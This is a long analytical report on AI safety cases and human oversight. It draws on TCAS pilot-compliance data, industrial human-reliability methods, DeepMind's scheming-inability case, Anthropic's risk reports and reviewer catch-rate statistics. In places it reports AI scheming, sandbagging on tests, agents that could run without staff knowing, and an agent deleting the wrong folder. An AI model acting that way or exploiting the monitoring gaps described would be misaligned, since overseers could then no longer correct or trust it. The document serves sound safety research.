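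TCAS can reverse its instructions if a situation gets worse. If it had told the Russian crew to descend and the DHL crew to climb, both would presumably have done so. But only the aircraft with the lower identification number could start a reversal, and that was the Russian one. Its TCAS calculations assumed that the crew would climb as instructed, even though they were descending, so until the last few seconds they showed the two aircraft passing safely.

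Another rule would have prevented a reversal even if the DHL aircraft had been in charge. TCAS could not reverse its instructions when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout. The designers wanted to avoid reversals just as one aircraft passed through the other's altitude, but they hadn't allowed for two aircraft descending side by side.

Researchers then searched European records and found ten similar events, including Überlingen, in which a crew flew opposite to its alert, the system did not reverse the alert, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated from these events that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about once every four years.

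### How often pilots responded as assumed

From June 2005 to January 2006, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory monitored collision alerts in aircraft around Boston. The assumption was that pilots told to climb would start within 5 seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. Only 13% of responses to climb alerts met it. In 63%, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or weakly, and in 24% they went the opposite way.

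Later studies used other definitions of compliance. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached just 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. They cite a 2010 estimate by Wesley Olson and Jessica Olszta, who used a similar definition. They also cite a 2009 Eurocontrol study that put European compliance with climb and descend alerts at 59%.

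*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives the most recent European figures, scoring a year of radar records in two ways. The first method checks whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed 8 seconds after the alert. This is stricter than TCAS itself, which assumes that the pilot waits 5 seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to climb, a pilot who does exactly this will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute after 8 seconds, and the first method will count the response as flying the wrong way. The second method checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as the assumed pilot could have by then.

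| Records | Complied with climb alerts | Complied with descend alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2005–06, full assumed response | 13% | not reported |
| US, 2010 estimate, lenient definition | 41% | 59% |
| US, 2008–16, lenient definition | 44% | 77% |
| Europe, first method | 22% | 25% |
| Europe, second method | 30% | 34% |

Across all types of alert, changing the measurement method raised European compliance from 38% to 55% and cut opposite responses from 34% to 1%. The 34% mostly reflected the time an airliner takes to change direction, so it would be a poor starting estimate of how often people do the opposite of a warning's instruction.

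Even with the fairer method, the assumption failed for climb and descend alerts. About two-thirds of these responses still fell short, and extra time didn't help. Among alerts still active after 12 seconds, pilots were following 21% of climb alerts and 31% of descend alerts. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary last updated in March 2025, gives the same overall results and notes that the reasons for non-compliance still need separate research.

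### Alerts that pilots could safely ignore

A compliance rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it counts necessary and unnecessary alerts together. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of alerts came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 alerts and found that about three-quarters probably arose from normal, safe procedures. American rules often let aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically, but TCAS can issue an alert when the gap is under 600 feet. American pilots may also decline to follow an alert if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight.

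This is a good defence of many pilots, but a weaker one for climb and descend alerts. Olszta and Olson found that 80% to 85% of the alerts caused by normal spacing told pilots only to limit or reduce their vertical speed. Climb and descend alerts made up about 35% of all alerts, so normal spacing probably explains only 30% to 40% of the climb and descend alerts. Approaches to parallel runways, where pilots often watch the neighbouring aircraft through the window, explain some of the others. But when Londner and Moss left those approaches out, compliance was still only 62%.

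European pilots didn't comply much better above 29,000 feet, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. They followed only 4 of 28 climb alerts there by the stricter method. A pilot's opinion that an alert was unnecessary isn't enough to show that it was. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* recommends combining that opinion with radar data and recordings from the aircraft, because each person involved saw only part of the event.

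Ignoring an alert is also different from flying against it. A pilot who stays level when the other aircraft is safely below has probably done no harm. One who descends after a climb alert may stay on a collision course, as happened at Überlingen, because the other crew may also be descending, on TCAS's instructions.

### Predicting the response from the situation

An average compliance rate of 56% might be harmless if pilots mostly ignore alerts they can see are unnecessary, but not if they ignore alerts about real danger at least as often. Londner and Moss tried to find out which situations lead pilots to comply, using 80,955 US encounters recorded between 2008 and 2016 in which the first alert was an instruction to climb or descend.

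They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables whose arrows point to it, so once those are known, the variables further back add no information. Software searched for a set of arrows that fitted the records well, with at most five pointing to any one variable. It selected these five for pilot response:

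- whether the alert required the pilot to reverse a climb or descent already under way
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the alert was a climb or a descent
- how far apart the aircraft were horizontally
- how fast the aircraft was already climbing or descending

The network gives a table of compliance rates for each combination. Pilots approaching parallel runways, descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute with the other aircraft less than a nautical mile away, complied more than 99.9% of the time when told to descend and 4% of the time when told to climb, which would mean abandoning the landing. The 99.9% figure isn't really evidence of reliance, because a pilot who was already descending could comply by carrying on as before.

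The table predicts individual responses much better than the average does. Its Brier score is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 56% in every case. Londner and Moss tested it on the same encounters they had built it from, which usually overstates a model's accuracy, though probably not by much with so many encounters.

They then ran almost four million simulated encounters, weighting each by how likely it was in American airspace. They measured how far TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one version, pilots had a 66% chance of complying with every alert. In another, the chance came from the table and varied by situation, but still averaged 66%. The estimated risk with TCAS was 21% higher in the second version when both aircraft had the system, and 11% higher when only one did.

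The average was the same, but in the simulation pilots tended to comply less often when complying would have helped most. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts would end in a near collision if the pilots did nothing, and that following an alert always prevents one. Pilots follow 70% of the 90 harmless alerts and 30% of the 10 dangerous ones, or 66% overall. A forecaster who assumes a 66% compliance rate for every alert expects 3.4 near collisions, but 7 occur.

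The 21% is uncertain. Some of the table's lowest compliance rates came from situations where pilots could probably see the other aircraft, such as departures from parallel runways. The simulation applied those rates to head-on encounters where pilots had to respond to avoid a possible collision. Real pilots might comply more often there, which would make 21% too high. The simulation also assumed that every pilot who complied responded after 5 seconds with an acceleration of 0.25 g. The Boston records suggest that few pilots respond that well, so the total risk may be higher than in either version.

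### Changes to the logic, the training and the autopilot

After Überlingen, researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed that TCAS stop assuming compliance when deciding whether to reverse an instruction. It would check the aircraft's recent movement and, if the crew wasn't following the alert, base its prediction on the aircraft's actual vertical speed. They also proposed dropping the 100-foot rule. Together, the changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft was in charge. Version 7.1 of TCAS includes the new reversal logic, but the system still assumes the 5-second, 0.25 g response when choosing its first instruction.

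Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing message, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "Level off, level off". According to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), some pilots had responded to the old message by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed down. In its *CRD to NPA 2010-03* (2010), the European regulator, EASA, supported making the new version compulsory to correct the safety problem.

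Under current training guidance, pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else. IATA, the airlines' trade association, and Eurocontrol also advise airlines to check each response in the flight data and go over it with the crew. It is hard to tell how much this has helped, because the definitions of compliance kept changing. But the low European figures date from long after Überlingen, so a forecaster shouldn't assume training will close a gap of this size.

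Automation may do more to raise compliance. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes an autopilot mode that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself. In more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of alerts. The mode makes compliance the default, whereas crews of older aircraft have to act to comply. The 91% comes from the manufacturer and, like any approval rate, doesn't measure how often the automation was right. When Airbus published the figure, only a little over 30% of the A320 and A330 aircraft in service had the mode switched on.

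Airbus introduced another function to reduce unnecessary alerts. It slows an aircraft's climb or descent near its assigned altitude, so that TCAS doesn't wrongly predict that the aircraft will continue through that altitude into another aircraft's path.

### How far the case carries over to AI

The compliance rates are a poor starting estimate for AI. As with drug alerts, ignoring a correct warning is underreliance, while approving an agent's dangerous command is overreliance. Pilots also train for TCAS alerts and seldom get one. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports one alert per 6,567 flight hours in European airspace, while a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Still, the European results suggest that making warnings rare won't by itself get people to follow them.

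The effect of the situation on the response probably carries over better. Pilots complied with only 29% of alerts that meant reversing what they were doing, a much lower rate than for other alerts. People supervising an AI agent may similarly be less likely to stop it when stopping means losing an hour's work or missing a deadline. A forecaster should therefore estimate the catch rate separately for such moments, especially if the agent's worst errors tend to happen then, because an accurate average over all errors could still give the wrong number of serious accidents.

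A good safety record is also weak evidence that people respond as designers expect. By 2007 there was about one mid-air collision per 100 million hours of jet flight, although few of the Boston responses matched the assumption in TCAS. Air traffic control prevents most conflicts before TCAS has to act, and when it does act, a weak response is often enough. Similarly, if an AI developer has seen no serious accidents, the reason may be other safeguards or a lack of dangerous errors so far, rather than careful users.

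Testing the assumption would be harder for AI. Radar shows where both aircraft went, regardless of what the pilots report, but a lawyer may need several hours to work out whether an AI-written contract was wrong. TCAS also changed slowly enough for researchers to combine eight years of records, and frequent model updates would make that difficult for an AI system. TCAS makes one narrow kind of decision, so engineers could specify the expected response in seconds and feet per minute. For an AI agent, a developer would have to specify which errors users should stop, how soon and in what circumstances.

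The change to the reversal logic may be the easiest part to copy. TCAS already had data showing that the Russian crew was descending, but its calculation didn't use it. An AI agent's software can record that a user has approved the last forty commands in under a second each. It could then stop counting that user's approval as a check, and require a second person or an automated review before the agent deletes anything.

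## Human oversight as an assumption in AI safety cases

The designers of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, quantified their assumption about pilots. AI developers usually make their assumptions about human oversight in a safety case or risk report, often without quantifying them. If reviewers catch far fewer errors than a developer assumed, the system may be much more dangerous than the developer concluded, even if every test of the model was accurate.

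### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this coding agent will not destroy a customer's data". An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, for example that the agent rarely proposes a destructive command and that users will stop most of those it does propose. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results for the first and a pilot with planted errors for the second. A defeater is a doubt that would overturn part of the case if it proved right. For example, users in the pilot may have checked more carefully than usual because they knew someone was watching. The developer has to answer each defeater with more evidence, change the system, or openly accept the remaining risk.

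*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model can't cause the harm. In a control argument, the model could cause it but safeguards stop it, and in a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause it but people can trust it not to. Human review can be one of the safeguards in a control argument. An inability argument can also depend on human review, though less visibly, because how much skill a model needs to do harm depends on how closely people watch it.

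Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked through a fragment of a case about cyberattacks in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If six components reached that level but the seventh, a claim about reviewers, warranted only 70% confidence, confidence in the whole fragment would fall to about 67%. This calculation treats the components as independent, and a developer with several separate arguments for the same claim might reach higher confidence.

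The catch rate that a safety case assumes is different from the developer's confidence that reviewers will reach it. The earlier worked forecast for a new agent gave about a 20% chance that users would catch more than 30% of the agent's errors. The developer could be very confident that users would catch at least 5%, but a safety case that required them to catch 30% would depend on a claim that is probably false.

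### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports an outside team's review of this argument.

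DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its situation, such as knowing how the company was using it. DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Human oversight determines how much stealth a model would need to cause severe harm. DeepMind assumed that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". In its view, ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same rare skill. This assumption sets the threshold for the stealth tests. If oversight is weaker than DeepMind supposed, a less stealthy model could cause severe harm, and falling short of the most skilled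 humans would no longer show that a model is safe.

DeepMind itself listed several reasons the comparison with employees might fail. A model might write code that reviewers can't fully understand, or act faster than they can follow. It might also have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee. People might oversee AI less closely than they oversee each other, especially if it gives them large amounts of code to review, and the company would have a financial incentive to let that happen.

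DeepMind also acknowledged weaknesses in its tests. The tasks might be too hard or too specific to show what the model could do in real work. The model might score higher with better supporting software, and it might have deliberately underperformed. The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future.

### An oversight premise with little evidence

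The outside reviewers' main objection to the premise that ordinary oversight works was that DeepMind had recognised these doubts without resolving them. DeepMind's diagram of the argument cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is evidence against the premise.

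DeepMind also didn't specify who would oversee the model's work, what they could block, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut the model down. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use only within DeepMind or by any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A forecaster would have no basis for estimating how often someone reviews an action, notices a problem or acts on it.

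The reviewers gave examples of ordinary oversight failing. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release. These are imperfect counterexamples, because both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's premise was part of an argument about deliberate harm. Knight's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

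The third example, the French bank Société Générale, is stronger. The bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid enormous bets from its controls. But the accidents are still relevant to a forecaster, because a reviewer who approves a harmful change made by mistake would probably approve the same change made on purpose.

It is unclear whether DeepMind based any decision to use the model on this safety case. The reviewers judged the case as though DeepMind had, which may be too strict for a research paper. They also praised it for being more explicit about its argument and limits than most developers' published justifications, and this openness made the weak premise easier to find.

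The premise could be true at first and later become false. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe teams that start by giving a model small jobs, such as writing tests, and find that it does them well. The teams gradually give it more freedom and check it less, much as experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically. Even a model that isn't scheming could then cause harm, because its mistakes could get through in the same way.

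### What the 2026 risk reports assume

In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted human review among several safeguards. Someone had to review all code manually before it entered the company's shared codebases, and employees routinely reported strange behaviour by the model. Automatic monitoring also covered at least 10% of most staff members' prompts to Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the risk that the model's misaligned actions would lead to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It admitted that it had put only modest effort into testing how reliable the employees' reports were.

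Anthropic's case depends less on human review than DeepMind's. Anthropic described eight routes to catastrophe and rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection on five and weak protection on three. It gave higher ratings to the evidence that the model wasn't inclined to cause harm. Still, it considered the safeguards essential on most routes and warned that a substantial change to them could substantially increase the risk.

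One part of Anthropic's argument requires very little of each person. If harmful information spread to hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, Anthropic thought that at least one person would probably come across it. The chance that somebody notices and reports a problem is:

Chance that at least one person reports it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of people who could see the problem, and p is each person's chance of noticing and reporting it. If 300 people each have a 1% chance, the chance that somebody reports it is 95%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is only 26%. The formula assumes that people notice independently, so it overestimates the chance of a report if they all tend to overlook the same thing. If only one reviewer sees a harmful change, the chance of a report is just p.

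In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but recommended red-teaming the review processes, including code review, to test whether bad work can get through. In an earlier version of the review, METR accepted the argument that somebody would notice when the model was used inside Anthropic, but not when outside customers used it. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But a good safety record may have little to do with how carefully people respond, as with mid-air collisions.

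The load on reviewers is also growing. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. If employees still wrote as much code as before, there would be at least five times as much to review, though they probably write less now. Requiring someone to review every change doesn't guarantee that the reviewer has time to understand it.

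To review an agent's work, staff must know that the agent is running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) raises doubts about this even more basic assumption. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without people knowing.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust that can request an external review of the new report had not requested one.

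Anthropic also disclosed a case in which flagged material never reached a reviewer. From May 2025 to April 2026, its safeguards against biological weapons did not run on conversations from platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. For those conversations, the chance that someone would review a flagged exchange was close to zero, regardless of how good the reviewers were.

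### What happens when the catch rate is wrong

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and its safety case assumes that reviewers will stop 90% of the harmful ones. The table compares that assumption with the catch rates of the paid testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment.

| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as assumed | 9 | 1 |
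| 13.6%, testers overall | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 5%, testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 |

If human overseers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, more than eight times as many get through as the safety case predicts. To offset this by improving the agent alone, the developer would have to cut its harmful actions from 10 to fewer than 1.2. A catch rate of 5% instead of 13.6% would make little further difference.

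Even a 90% catch rate may be too low if a single harmful action would be catastrophic. If an AI system attempts ten harmful actions and reviewers catch each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Reviewers would need a catch rate of about 99.5% to have a 95% chance of stopping all ten.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If two reviewers each miss half of the harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 25%. If they miss exactly the same actions, both will miss 50%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the general formula is:

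Share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate, and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.5 and r at 0.4, 35% of the harmful actions get past both reviewers, or 3.5 of the ten.

Reviewers' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because reviewers often have the same training, information and deadlines. The second reviewer may also check less carefully after seeing that the first has approved the work. Using AI as the second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers were especially likely to miss the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. Using several AI reviewers may not help much either. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, especially among the more accurate models.

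### A study that assumed its reviewers' success

Assumptions about reviewers also affect whether an agent saves any work. In a September 2026 study, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Under the policy they evaluated, answers above a chosen confidence level would go through automatically, and a clinician would review the rest. They calculated reliability as follows:

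Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × review success

Review success is the chance that a reviewed case ends with the right answer. Chatrath and colleagues did not have clinicians review the cases, so they assumed a review success of 90% and then tried other values. For each value, they looked for the least review each system would need to meet each of 31 reliability targets.

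With the AI systems' answers unchanged, lowering review success from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review from 53.0% to 76.3%. It also reduced the highest reliability target that any system could meet without sending every case to a clinician, from at least 85% to 77.5%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, the selected policy was to review every case.

The effect could be larger in practice, because the calculation treats review success as fixed and clinicians who had to review 44% more cases might review them less well. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, which suggests that this risk is real. Lower review success would then require more review, which could lower review success further.

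A given rate of review success is also easier to reach than the same catch rate, because review success includes cases that the AI had already answered correctly. The study's figures imply that, for a reliability target of 76%, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in about 55% of the cases that would go to review. Even if clinicians never changed a right answer to a wrong one, they would have to correct about 78% of its mistakes to reach 90% review success. By comparison, the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study ended with the right answer in 44% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

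Chatrath and colleagues calculated a break-even figure for each system, the lowest rate of review success at which it would still meet its target. For the 76% target, this was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. By the same rough calculation as before, clinicians would need to correct about 29% of Sonnet 5's mistakes, but 77% of Luna's. If they corrected 44%, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target and Luna would not, so the same error in the assumed rate of review success could matter for one system but not the other.

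### How nuclear and chemical plants count on people

For decades, nuclear engineers have used human reliability analysis to estimate the chance that operators will fail at a task. They include it in the plant's risk calculation, alongside the chances that pumps and valves will fail. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out a widely used method in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, and adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and inexperience, and for the chance that one error makes another more likely.

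The handbook assigns a 10% chance of missing an error to a person who checks someone else's routine work using written materials, which matches the 90% catch rate in the example above. Without written materials, the chance rises to 20%. A very low workload, which makes it hard to stay alert, doubles the basic error probability. Time matters even more. A control-room crew's basic chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event is 100% if the crew has one minute, 10% if it has ten minutes, and 1% if it has twenty.

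Swain and Guttmann also defined five levels of dependence between errors. The table shows the results of their formulas for two reviewers who each miss half of the harmful actions.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Share that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| Low | 52.5% | 26% |
| Moderate | 57% | 29% |
| High | 75% | 37.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 50% |

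The levels are crude, but an analyst has to choose one and defend the choice. American guidance from 2005 adds that analysts should not normally put the combined chance of human failure in one accident sequence below about one in 100,000, however many human checks there are.

AI developers can reuse the handbook's method more safely than its probabilities. Many of the probabilities rest partly on expert judgement, and they describe trained staff following plant procedures. Researchers who compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in simulators also found that different teams of analysts could produce widely varying estimates for the same task.

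Chemical plants and refineries use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. Engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without safeguards. An operator who fails to respond to the alarm 10% of the time reduces overflows to once a century. An automatic shutoff that fails 1% of the time reduces them further, to once every 10,000 years. Engineers normally can't claim a failure rate below 10% for an operator responding to an ordinary alarm. A standard guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, advises against claiming a rate below 1%, however simple the operator's task.

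Engineers have to justify even the assumption that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm 10% of the time. The alarm must not depend on the equipment that caused the problem, and the operator must know what to do and have enough time to do it. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers could not reasonably assume a 90% success rate under those conditions.

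A developer who assumes that users will catch 90% of an agent's harmful commands is claiming the highest reliability that a plant could normally claim for a trained operator responding to a clear alarm. The operator knows from the alarm that something may be wrong and has a written response to follow. The user's job is usually harder, because a permission prompt can look much the same whether the command is safe or dangerous, and the user has to work out what the command would do.

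### Writing an assumption that someone can check

To be checkable, an oversight assumption needs a number, the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it and an expiry date. A law that requires human oversight doesn't supply any of these. The table shows how a developer might write the assumption for the agent in the earlier worked forecast.

| Part | Hard to check | Possible to check |
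|---|---|---|
| Number | Users oversee the agent's actions | Users stop at least 7% of commands that would delete customer data, before the agent runs them |
| Conditions | Normal use | Each user approves every command manually and sees no more than 50 prompts a session |
| Evidence | Users are experienced professionals | Pilot users caught 21 of 60 planted errors, and the developer lowered the estimate to allow for rarer errors and longer sessions |
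| Expiry | None | Six months, or sooner if the model, the default settings or the users' work changes |

The 7% is the lower end of the adjusted forecast's 90% range. A developer could use the average of 21% to plan staffing, but a safety case should hold even if reviewers do worse than expected. Chatrath and colleagues similarly recommend using the lower confidence limit when the review success rate is estimated from a sample. At 7%, about nine in ten harmful actions would get through, so this developer needs other safeguards or a narrower use for the agent. The case should also state the break-even catch rate, which is the lowest rate at which its conclusion still holds. A mistake about oversight matters much less if that rate is zero than if it is 50%.

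The conditions matter because sessions without manual approval lower the overall catch rate. If 40% of sessions ran on automatic approval, and harmful commands were equally common in them, the 7% catch rate would fall to 4.2%.

Approval records are not enough evidence that human reviewers catch errors. Tan points out that a rule requiring people to review everything doesn't record who checked what, or against which requirements. Testing reviewers with planted errors gives better evidence, but supporting a high catch rate takes many of them. If reviewers miss none of n planted errors, the developer can be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Supporting a 90% catch rate therefore takes about 30 planted errors with none missed, and supporting 99% takes about 300. If reviewers miss even one, the developer needs a larger test.

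The expiry date should come with a list of changes that would end the assumption early. Chatrath and colleagues suggest that the developer redo the calculation with the existing test results if only the estimate of review success changes, and run the tests again if the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes materially. For an agent that asks for permission, a large increase in prompts per session should also trigger a new pilot, even if the model is the same, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

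## Checking the forecast after release and acting on it

Once a system is in use, its developer can check an assumption about how people oversee it against what users actually do in their own work. The developer has to decide beforehand what to record, because ordinary logs don't show what share of the system's errors users catch.

### What to record

Four records are worth keeping, and each needs something to compare it with.

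| Record | Compare it with | Worrying result | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | The forecast | Well below it | The planted errors were harder to spot than real ones |
| Override rate | The AI's error rate | Fewer overrides than errors | The audit overestimated the error rate |
| Review time | The time a competent check takes | Much shorter | The reviewer had already seen the material |
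| Skill without AI | The same people's earlier results | A decline | The cases have become harder |

The override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate:

Catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ AI's error rate

Suppose experts audit 400 of a system's outputs, without knowing what users did with them, and find 20 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If users override 2% of outputs, they catch at most 40% of the errors. If half of those overrides reject correct work, they catch only 20%. The audit has to continue after release because a falling override rate can have different causes. If a new model halves the error rate, equally careful users should override about half as many errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, users are either missing more errors or rejecting less correct work.

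The developer can estimate how long a competent check takes by timing reviewers who catch planted errors. Someone who approves a 300-line change in four seconds hasn't read it. A long review is much weaker evidence of careful reading, since the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests two further warning signs: review time that doesn't rise as the agent's work gets more complicated, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes go up.

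They also warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance. The records are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer could wait a minute before clicking, or reject a few harmless actions to look attentive. Planted errors are harder to game, though reviewers may learn to recognise them. Reporting results only by team would remove much of the incentive, but the employer would no longer know which reviewer needed a break.

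### Four catches in thirty

Suppose the forecast was that users would catch 35% of planted errors, which implies 10 or 11 of the first 30, but they catch only 4. If the true rate were 35%, the chance of 4 or fewer catches would be about 1 in 130.

But a sensible forecast is a range. If the developer expressed it as Beta(7, 13), which has a mean of 35% and a 90% range of about 19% to 53%, the chance of four or fewer catches in 30 cases is about 6%. The result is surprising but doesn't prove that the forecasting method was bad. Updating the forecast with the 4 catches and 26 misses gives Beta(11, 39), which has a mean of 22% and a 90% range of roughly 13% to 32%.

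The developer's next step depends on the safety case's break-even catch rate. If that rate is 30%, the chance that users exceed it has fallen from about 67% to 9%, and the developer should suspend any use that depends on their exceeding it while investigating. If it is 5%, the developer can carry on and plant another 30 errors. At the 13% catch rate observed in the sample, users would miss a third more errors than at 35%.

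The investigation should start with the test. If ten people saw three errors each, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 30 errors gave only about as much information as 21 independent ones. If the true catch rate were 35%, an equally poor result, 3 or fewer catches in 21, would then have about a 3% chance of occurring. The planted errors may also have been unlike the system's real ones.

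If the test was fair, the other records help locate the problem. Very short reviews suggest that people aren't really checking, perhaps because the system asks too often. If people spend long enough and still miss the errors, they may not know how to recognise them, in which case asking less often won't help much.

A developer who repeats the test every month should set the alarm level in advance. With 30 errors a month and a true catch rate of 35%, an alarm at four or fewer catches would go off by chance in about 9% of years. If the true rate fell to 15%, the alarm would go off in only about half of the months. Raising the level to five would detect the drop in 71% of months, but it would also cause a false alarm in about a quarter of years.

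### Fewer questions about larger decisions

If people are approving requests without reading them, the developer should ask for approval less often. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. The developer could also list the actions an agent may take without approval, so that users are asked only about the rest. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which is weak evidence that they pay more attention to larger decisions.

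However, an agent's actions can differ from its plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Mitchell et al., 2026) reports that experienced developers cope with reviewing agents' work partly by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions. An agent can propose a harmless plan and then delete the wrong folder while carrying it out. Reviewing finished work in batches would reveal the deletion, but too late if there was no backup. Batches also concentrate the risk, because a reviewer who approves one without checking it misses every error in it. Batch review therefore suits work that people can undo, but irreversible actions still need a separate check beforehand.

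### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them record their own view first, complete a checklist or wait for a timer. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who recruited 200 people online and gave them deliberately wrong suggestions from a simulated AI. Participants did better with forcing than with explanations of the AI's answer. A separate 2021 study found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong.

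*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a statistical reason to get the person's view first. Someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check on it, because they will tend to make the same mistakes as the machine.

Participants disliked the forcing, though, and it most helped those who already enjoyed thinking hard. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such friction but says that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand effort. Forcing could therefore raise the catch rate in a pilot and then drive the least careful users to another product. The evidence on accuracy is also mixed, as the earlier experiments with radiologists showed.

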